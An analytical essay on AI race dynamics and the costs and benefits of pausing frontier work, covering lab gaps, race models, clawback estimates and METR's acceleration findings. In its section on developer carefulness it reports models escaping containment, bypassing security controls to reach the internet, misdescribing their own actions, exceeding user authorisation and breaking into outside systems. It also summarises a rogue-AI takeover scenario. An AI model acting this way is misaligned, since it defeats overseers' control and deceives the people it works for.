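The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. It found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, or one point roughly every 26 days.

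The leading American companies are close together. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. Small differences on this scale don't mean much. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, a gap equivalent to less than three months of progress. The uncertainty range around each score was at least 11 points wide, so their order could easily have been reversed.

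Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real gaps longer.

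The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average, and 8 points lower. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such differences arise because companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an earlier model with exactly the same score. Comparing an open model with the next closed model above it makes the gap look too short, because the frontier would have passed the open model's score a little earlier if progress were smooth, while comparing it with the next closed model below makes the gap look too long.

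The gap also depends on which skill is measured. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on cybersecurity alone and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

Estimates of China's position vary more. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the two countries trading the lead since early 2025 and the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A small percentage can still represent months of work, but the two sources also conflict on whether China ever led. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so on Raschka's index the gap in December was about three months at most.

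These gaps limit how long one developer can delay the frontier. Suppose the leader is L days ahead of the next developer and stops for D days, while everyone else continues at the same speed. The next level of capability then arrives D or L days later, whichever is smaller. A company with a 30-day lead would delay the frontier by 30 days whether it paused for 42 days or closed for good. If it were level with a competitor, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in October, its pause would not delay the frontier.

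Competitors may not continue at the same speed when one developer holds back. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced models and methods to steal. They were arguing for national regulation, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale when one company stops. Its followers would probably reach its old position quickly, since they can learn from what it has already released, and then find it harder to go further. However, a competitor that sees a chance to take the lead may spend more to get there.

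### Whether the replacements are less careful

OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to take over if Anthropic stops, and it held back several times in 2026. In August it paused training of its most advanced models (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. In September it paused that training again after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. A week later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

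The model OpenAI postponed had got worse on two important safety tests, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. It didn't always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised. On the day news of the delay came out, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper, faster model for office work and programming. Anthropic gave it cybersecurity safeguards previously kept for stronger models.

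When OpenAI held back, its competitor Anthropic carried on. Anthropic presumably planned the release well before then, so it is poor evidence that companies speed up to exploit each other's pauses. But it does show that a developer that takes safety seriously can be the one that gains from a pause.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of care than they might seem, because two of them followed serious failures of control. Stopping after a model escapes shows more care than carrying on, but less than preventing the escape. Anthropic's record is also flawed, because its models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

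The difference may be larger among developers further behind the leaders. Moonshot's good safety score in *DeepSight* suggests that Chinese developers aren't all careless. But Moonshot's models are open-weight, so anyone who downloads them can train away their safeguards. A closed model from a less careful company may therefore be safer than an open one from a more careful company, at least against deliberate misuse.

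If Anthropic pauses and OpenAI or Google takes over with similar protections, the gap in risk (Ru − Rs) is close to zero and little is lost. An open-weight developer would get ahead only if all the leading companies paused for much longer.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic held back by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on the 30th that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, including alignment.

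Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's policy didn't obviously require any of this. An Anthropic model led Raschka's index in early December, but its competitors were close, and under the policy Anthropic promises a delay only when its lead is clear. Anthropic had warned nine months earlier that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but it apparently decided that a short pause was acceptable.

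The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than the delay mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their training methods on the models they have, then use those improvements when the large run begins.

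The waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that keeping it while AI increasingly speeds up its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The total can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, but it isn't much longer because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A close competitor that didn't wait could get there first, which would shorten the delay to the frontier.

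Small delays are a problem for both sides of the argument. With the invented figures used earlier, a month of preparation reduces risk by half a percentage point, so two and a half days reduce it by about 0.04 points. That is a very small benefit to weigh against the competitive disadvantage. But it also means that if Anthropic had started the training run on schedule, the lost preparation time would have added very little risk.

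At the earlier threshold of 3.3 percentage points a month, a delay of two and a half days raises the safer design's chance of winning by about 0.3 points. Counting only these two effects, the delay does more harm than good if it reduces Anthropic's influence over later designs by more than that. Nobody can measure a company's influence that precisely, so it is hard to tell which choice is better.

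The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the extra people working on safety find a serious fault in the next model, or better security stops someone from stealing it, that could matter far more than a few days. The company could have moved some of those people without delaying the run, but then it would have trained the model before they finished.

The estimate of a few days covers one late training run, so it does not measure the effect of Anthropic's whole existence, including years of competition for customers, investment and talent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks this is worth it because a leader can push others towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Lifland objects because he thinks making the risk very small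 would take many years of slowdown, far more than any company's lead or the American lead over China.

### A model of the race

The calculations so far have held each developer's level of care fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman instead used a simple mathematical model in which competition makes teams less careful.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score, c − s, builds powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. A team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety of 0.7 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety of 0.2, which scores 0.3 and brings an 80% chance of disaster. In this case the more capable team loses because it chose more safety, as Anthropic feared.

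The more capable team can do better by giving up some of its safety. How much it has to give up depends on enmity, e, which is how strongly the teams dislike losing to each other. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, so it doesn't mind who wins safely if e is 0 and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of g. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's s by more than g, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − g. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Cutting safety to win is therefore worthwhile if

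s − g > s × (1 − e), which is the same as s > g / e

The leader can stay ahead by choosing a safety level of g / e, where g is the gap and e is enmity, or complete safety if g / e is more than 1. In the example, the gap is 0.3, so with enmity of 0.5 the leader can choose safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

The table shows what happens when a third team joins these two, which have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5.

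| Newcomer's capability | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

A weak newcomer has no effect on the race. One that comes second makes the race more dangerous by putting more pressure on the leader, and one that leads narrowly makes it more dangerous still. The newcomer makes the race safer only if its capability is above 1.1, where its lead over the old leader is larger than the old leader's lead over the runner-up was.

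These newcomers have the same enmity as everyone else. A more careful newcomer might have no enmity and want only to avoid a disaster. If it came second, it would never cut safety to win, so the leader could stay at 0.6 if it believed the newcomer. With a capability of 0.9, the newcomer would do better to stay out of the race, because winning would mean accepting an 80% chance of disaster instead of 40%. With a capability of 1.2, it should join. In this example, even a well-intentioned developer should join only if it would have a large lead.

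In the model, a team's departure can raise or lower the risk. With three teams at capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the second team leaves, it falls to 40%. If the leader leaves, it rises to 80%, because the two remaining teams are closer together. But if the third team's capability were 0.2, the leader's departure would reduce the risk to 20%. So to tell whether withdrawing would help, a careful leader needs to know both how far ahead it is and how close the teams behind it are to each other.

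Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and greater enmity can both make disaster more likely. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 75% with three and 80% with four, as the average gap between the top two shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5. They were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. Public rankings such as Epoch's make it easier for AI companies to tell whether they are behind.

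The gaps between companies in 2026 look more like the narrow gaps in the table than the wide ones, which counts against a careful company joining the race. But the model assumes that safety always slows developers down, which wasn't true of RLHF. The model also has a single winner, while in 2026 several companies have powerful systems at once, and any of them could cause a disaster. The care taken by the second and third developers therefore matters more than it does in the model.

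### Two essays from 2022

People were arguing about restraint before any leading company had tried it on this scale. In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He was struck by how friendly people who feared AI were with the people building it. He compared this to oil companies and environmental campaigners considering themselves part of the same fossil fuel community.

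Alexander then explained why this might make sense. The leading laboratories at the time, DeepMind and OpenAI, had founders who took the danger seriously. If campaigners managed to slow them down, companies that cared less, such as Meta, might take the lead, and after them China. Open hostility would also alienate safety researchers' friends inside the laboratories, who might one day be able to use the researchers' work.

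Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, took the other side that December in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without properly considering it. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because a developer that wins a race to build uncontrollable AI may be destroyed along with everyone else, rather than gain weapons, as the winner of an ordinary arms race does. If so, racing is a mistake even when others do it, and a developer that understands the danger has a selfish reason to stop.

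Alexander was right that followers would be close behind. Epoch gave Meta's Muse Spark a score of 155.1 in April 2026, about four points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and Moonshot is a few months behind the best closed models. He was also right about the value of having friends inside the companies. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. His division between careful leaders and careless followers fits the evidence less well, since some of the most serious losses of control in 2026 happened at the leading companies.

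Grace was right that slowing down was a real option. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed frontier work, and their chief executives had called for the whole industry to slow down. Her point about the arms race depends on how likely disaster is. A developer that expects a 90% chance of losing control gains little by winning, but one that expects a 5% chance may still want to be first, especially if it thinks its rival would be more reckless. Amodei, for example, opposes a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

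Grace also thought people in other countries could probably see the same danger. There is now a little evidence for this. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and such a hotline would be of little use unless both governments worried about accidents.

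## How much time capabilities work costs, and what that time is worth

The calculations so far assume that every month of preparation is equally valuable and that a lost month is never regained. People who defend some capabilities work dispute both assumptions. They think part of the lost time is regained later, when safety researchers and governments can make better use of it.

### Why losing time might be so serious

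Soares believes that if people build AGI before they understand it, it will kill everyone at once, so he wrote in *Request* that pushing the frontier "contributes significantly in expectation to the destruction of everything I know and love". He thinks building AGI eventually is "imperative", but he wants people to understand it first, and each advance at the frontier leaves less time for that.

Soares had also applied this concern to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He supported the research and thought that in 2023 it wasn't close to findings that would make AI much more capable. But he expected that if the field ever became good enough to matter for safety, its researchers would find serious capability improvements first, so they would need to start keeping such findings private before then. He suggested a network of people from different organisations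 who would share their results and promise not to use them to push the frontier. He accepted that secrecy slows research, and that publishing could in principle improve the odds even if it shortened the time left, but he doubted that publishing did so in practice.

There was little evidence on whether interpretability research had advanced capabilities. One commenter on Soares's request thought it had contributed almost nothing, and suggested that researchers check by measuring a model's general ability as well as its safety. Another pointed to Hyena, a design meant to let language models handle much longer texts, whose developers cited Anthropic's interpretability work. But the citation doesn't show that they needed that work, and Hyena didn't replace the transformer.

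Other commenters objected to the goal. One believed people should try to advance safety faster than capabilities, even if that brings AGI sooner. Another pointed out that people go on suffering during a delay from problems that AI could solve. The formula used so far leaves out this suffering because it includes only the risk of catastrophe.

A third commenter imagined a plan that uses some time but gets the world 10% of the way to a safe AGI, with a 20% chance of also persuading regulators to act. Soares's request didn't cover plans like this, and judging one requires knowing how much time it uses.

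### Progress that waits for someone to take it

An overhang is progress that no one has made yet but that could come quickly once someone invests in it. Kaj Sotala, a former AI strategy researcher, used this idea in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position*. He argued that if people delayed capabilities research, others could take it up later with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain. Progress might then come in a sudden spurt, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new kind of system.

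The LessWrong reader's point about scarce hardware and robots is another reason not to wait. A commenter under Sotala's post described an extreme case. Suppose someone could have built an AGI in 1999 or 2009, but only on a special supercomputer of which one or two existed. It would have had nowhere to copy itself, whereas an AGI built in 2029 might run on billions of machines. The early system would be safer if researchers took decades to make it run on ordinary computers, because people could experiment on it in the meantime. If they took only months, the danger would arrive sooner.

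AI has developed more like the second case. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so a new level of ability doesn't stay on one company's computers for long.

The point about robots has held up better. In the podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed. An AGI built now would therefore have few capable robots to use, but it might not need them at first. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario in which billions of copies of rogue AI systems take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government.

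In 2023 Christiano argued that the risk would have been lower if people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger research community and many more of the slower computers of the time. Going further would have been very expensive, and therefore easier to regulate, and AI would already have been using a large share of the world's computers. But he thought that speeding up from 2023 onward was harmful on balance, because by then society was investing much more in understanding AI and the next few large increases in computing power were already on their way.

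### Christiano's calculation

Christiano also estimated how much time an overhang returns. He was writing about language model agents, which he thought were an unusually safe way to build AI, but he left that safety advantage out of the estimate.

Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, he expected investment to rise quickly and the easiest improvements to be made soon after. Making those improvements early would leave fewer for later, so later progress would slow and regain some of the lost time. He called this clawback. Buying chips works similarly. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train larger models next year, but then they have to wait for the manufacturer to make more chips and eventually build new factories.

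His best guess was that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would return half a day later. He was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a later day was worth about twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers would be studying systems much more like the dangerous ones. If c is the fraction of a day returned and w is the value of a later day compared with one now, the overall effect is

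−1 + c × w

With his numbers, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. If a quarter of a day comes back, the total is −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so each day gained has the same effect as losing half a day of present preparation. If 0.9 days come back, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and speeding up improves preparation.

| Fraction of a day returned | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
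|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Small changes in either guess reverse the answer, and Christiano described himself as ambivalent.

The calculation makes a large difference to the early-design argument. If a quarter of the lost time is recovered and is worth twice as much, a lost month in the earlier invented example does half as much harm, so careful capabilities work is worthwhile if it speeds up AI by less than three months, rather than less than six weeks. If half is recovered at that value, the speedup does no net harm, and any improvement in the design makes the work worthwhile.

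But this can't justify capabilities research in general. Christiano pointed out that if every part of AI development moved a day ahead, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day sooner, so the average clawback across all kinds of progress is zero and some kinds must have a negative clawback. He thought the clawback was above zero for software and well below zero for better or more plentiful chips. If the clawback from faster chips is minus half a day, for example, the overall effect is −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2.

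Capabilities work recovers the lost time only if it is in an area that others have neglected and will invest in later. Agents may have been such an area in early 2023, but by 2026 the leading companies were training their strongest models to work as agents. Even if Christiano's estimate of half a day was right then, it is probably too high for the same work now.

### Which obstacle comes last

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, doubts that anyone can make this kind of estimate. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023), he agrees that some safety work has to wait for the "endgame", the period when people are experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control. But he compares bringing the endgame forward to having every safety researcher hibernate for several years and then start work again. He thinks they would do better to stay awake, do what they can now, and still do the rest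 later.

Speeding up capabilities work could help if it made the endgame longer as well as earlier. Byrnes thinks that judging whether it would requires guessing the order in which researchers will overcome the obstacles to AGI. Sotala, for instance, worried that better neuroscience would make the endgame shorter. Byrnes replied that Sotala could equally have argued that better neuroscience is what's needed now to start the endgame sooner.

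Suppose AGI needs a new algorithm and a certain number of chips, and the chips will be ready in 2032. If researchers would otherwise find the algorithm in 2030, finding it a year earlier doesn't bring AGI any closer and gives them an extra year to study it. They regain the whole year later, so with later time worth twice as much, the effect is −1 + 1 × 2 = 1. If they would otherwise find it in 2034, finding it a year earlier brings AGI a year closer. They regain no time, so the effect is −1. The same research is therefore either very helpful or very harmful, depending on whether the chips or the algorithm would come last. Someone with no idea which it will be should expect an effect of zero, the same as Christiano's best guess.

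Byrnes himself thinks the algorithm will be the last part of AGI to arrive. He believes the world already has enough computing power to run AGI once somebody knows how to build it. In a comment under Sotala's post, he accepted that there may be smaller obstacles that would take months to overcome today and weeks in a decade, such as the software that prepares programs to run on Nvidia's chips, but he could see no other obstacle that would add years.

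### When safety researchers can use the time

Sotala gave up AI strategy research because so much depended on what AGI would look like, and he had no way to find out. He thought capable systems would give researchers something concrete to study. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, would confidently make up answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly, which gave safety researchers an example of something close to deception. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix this, since customers want correct answers. Amodei has made a similar point, comparing a slowdown in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

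A commenter on Sotala's post replied that most capabilities research does little to explain how AI works. In the commenter's analogy, someone who tries a new engine and finds that it runs surprisingly well learns very little unless they fit it with thermometers and pressure gauges. Sotala answered that nobody can fit gauges to an engine that doesn't exist yet.

Byrnes thinks early time is valuable because some work can't be hurried. Working out new concepts may take years, however many people a company hires, and spreading them can take even longer. Byrnes compares this to the spread of evolution and plate tectonics, which some scientists never accepted, so wide agreement had to wait for a new generation. Researchers also need time to build and test complicated tools and to train new colleagues. If they discover the whole approach to AGI is wrong after all this, they may not have time to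 start again.

Events since 2023 give each side some support. Outside researchers could not have learned in mid-2023 how well reasoning models' notes would reveal attempts to cheat, because companies hadn't released such models. Studying capable systems has taught them a lot about how AI goes wrong but hasn't given them a dependable way to prevent it. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Christiano said that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Byrnes had warned that a researcher might reproduce a failure and still not know how to fix it, or apply a fix that only hides it.

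Another commenter under Sotala's post asked which is better: ten more years with the right kind of AI available to study only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year with the right kind of AI is worth v years without it, the first option is worth 8 + 2v and the second 6v. They are equal when v is 2, which is Christiano's guess. The six years are better if Amodei's comparison with bacteria is right, because v is then much higher than 2. If the most important work is slow and conceptual, v is below 2 and the ten years are better.

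However, the example assumes that starting earlier gives researchers three times as long with the right systems. If AI arrives four years sooner and they still have only two years with it, the shorter period is worth 4 + 2v, which is four years less than the longer one whatever v is. Anyone who speeds up AI to help safety research therefore needs a reason to think the work will lengthen the final stage.

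Christiano thought in 2023 that governments responded mainly to what AI could already do, and that a day of policy work was worth far more than two days had been a few years earlier. He expected its value to double several more times. But a legislature that becomes more interested in AI still needs time to write a law and set up a regulator. Byrnes expected AGI to become harder to delay as it got closer, because more governments and companies would think they could reach it by sprinting.

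### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

All these arguments date from a time when people did nearly all AI research. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much that had changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

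The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

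METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. This somewhat supports Byrnes's view that better methods can speed up progress without a matching increase in computing power. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers go faster, the same reason Soares gave for keeping research private.

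Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps, using the usual idea that AI improves through a combination of better algorithms and more computing power for training:

- Suppose better algorithms normally account for half of progress and computing power for the other half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they normally account for two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
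- Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, four times as much labour only doubles the pace of discovery, and nine times as much triples it. The range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes a range of about 4 to 9.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. After several months, Cotra's estimate rises to about 10.

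Anthropic's staff say they are now about 12 times as productive with the company's internal models. That is close to Cotra's figure, though people may misjudge their own productivity.

If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, the acceleration could compound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that this had already happened. All the project's forecasters now expect that a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace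 its human ones in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

There are also reasons to expect slower progress. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of research tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress may slow as research depends more on judgement. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI ability will produce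 systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

### Whether lost time still comes back

Clawback depends on what will make research faster later. Suppose a piece of research would take a company one day now, but only half a day later, once it has hired more people and bought more chips. Doing the work now therefore brings AGI only half a day closer. The other half day is clawed back, which gives Christiano's figure of 0.5.

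Now suppose research will become twice as fast only because the company's own models will be doing it. If the company does the work today, it gets those models a day sooner, so the faster research and every later step also happen a full day sooner. None of that time is regained later, so the overall effect is −1 however valuable later days are.

In practice, AI speeds up research, but factories still have to make the chips and companies still have to hire people. Some clawback should therefore remain, although the supply of chips and staff has less time to grow if AGI is close. Suppose that growth doubles the speed of research every two years, apart from anything AI adds.

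| Time until AGI | Fraction of a day returned | Effect if a later day is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 year | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| 6 months | 0.16 | −0.68 |

The doubling time is invented, and work in a neglected area could yield more. But compounding weakens clawback both by bringing AGI closer and by making progress depend more on earlier progress. If compounding stalls because good ideas run out, AGI will be further away and more of the lost time will be recovered.

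In 2023, Christiano expected the effects of automation to cancel out. It would make lost time harder to recover but make each later day more valuable, since AI would be doing safety research too. For example, if automation halves the fraction of lost time recovered from 0.5 to 0.25 and doubles the value of a later day from two to four, the overall effect is still zero.

For that to work, AI has to speed up preparation as much as it speeds up capabilities. METR's evidence of faster progress comes from well-specified tasks, while much safety research depends on judgement that models still lack. AI also can't do much to shorten the time people need to agree on a law or come to trust a new idea. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

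Companies also have to give safety research enough of the automated labour. A commenter under Byrnes's post saw this as a reason to start sooner. At the beginning of 2023, the commenter counted three companies with access to the most powerful models. One of them, Anthropic, focused on safety, so perhaps a third of automated research would be safety research. If five more companies that cared little about safety caught up over the next two years, the share would fall to an eighth.

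This assumes that Anthropic would use nearly all its automated researchers for safety, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly it is improving its models. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the investigation before METR reached a conclusion. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much its safety research benefits from the acceleration.

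### Christiano's call for a pause

By November 2026 Christiano was calling for a pause. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He told Patel that on the current path there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year at roughly 10%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

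Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company built a dangerous system and then tried to delay using it, China or someone else might steal the system or the method for building it. The company would then find it very hard to slow down, even if it could see that its models were getting out of control. He also thinks that companies and governments may not notice in time when things start to go wrong. As for alignment, the hope is that AI systems will solve it themselves while they are rapidly improving.

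Christiano has only partly reversed his position. In 2023 he wrote that if existing language models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down. He also thought time was most valuable near the arrival of powerful AI, which is when he now wants companies to pause.

But several assumptions behind his calculation no longer fit. He was comparing a day in 2023 with a more valuable day some years later. If superintelligence may be a year away, today is already one of those valuable days, and a day next year may be worth no more. If the two days are equally valuable, speeding up does harm unless the whole day is regained later. Even his highest estimate, that 0.9 of the day is regained, gives a net loss of 0.1. The calculation also assumed that people could make good use of the later time. A company that can't safely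 slow down, because someone may steal its models, can't use much of it.

The risk of theft is also a reason to pause before the danger is certain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", or making sure people can hold back AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. Building the brakes includes improving security, which companies need time to do.

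A pause also creates an overhang, because companies can keep buying chips while they aren't improving their algorithms, and may then progress quickly when the pause ends. The calculation then works in reverse. Each day of pause gains a day now but loses c days later, each worth w times as much as a day now, so its value is 1 − c × w. With Christiano's 2023 figures the value is zero, and he said at the time that he was ambivalent about many kinds of pause. With AGI a year away and the invented growth rate used above, c is 0.29. A day of pause is then worth about 0.7 days if later time has the same value as time now, and about 0.4 if later time is worth twice as much.

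## Whether a careful leader raises other developers' standards

A company that brings powerful AI closer could still lower the overall risk if its competitors copy its precautions. They could do that without building on its designs, so this defence of careful companies holds even if early designs don't get locked in. Amodei calls this effect the "race to the top" and says the idea led to Anthropic's founding.

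### How Amodei expects it to work

Amodei describes several ways one company's conduct can influence others. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its responsible practices help it recruit, so companies that lose candidates have a reason to adopt similar practices, and customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure. Publishing detailed analyses of risk also helps the public oversee the industry.

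Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite a practice that had little to do with their choice.

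Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension", because the leading company has more influence on others and also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully.

That footnote weakens the case for being first. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each lost month adds half a percentage point of risk. A leading company might persuade others to adopt practices that lower the risk by 4 points, but bring powerful AI six months closer, which adds 3. From a close second place, it might lower the risk by only 3 points but bring powerful AI two months closer, which adds 1. It would then reduce risk by 2 points overall in second place, compared with 1 point in the lead. Nobody has measured either effect for a real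 company, but someone who wants Anthropic to lead needs to show that the extra influence outweighs the risk from the extra speed.

### Safety policies

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In its own assessment of the results, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

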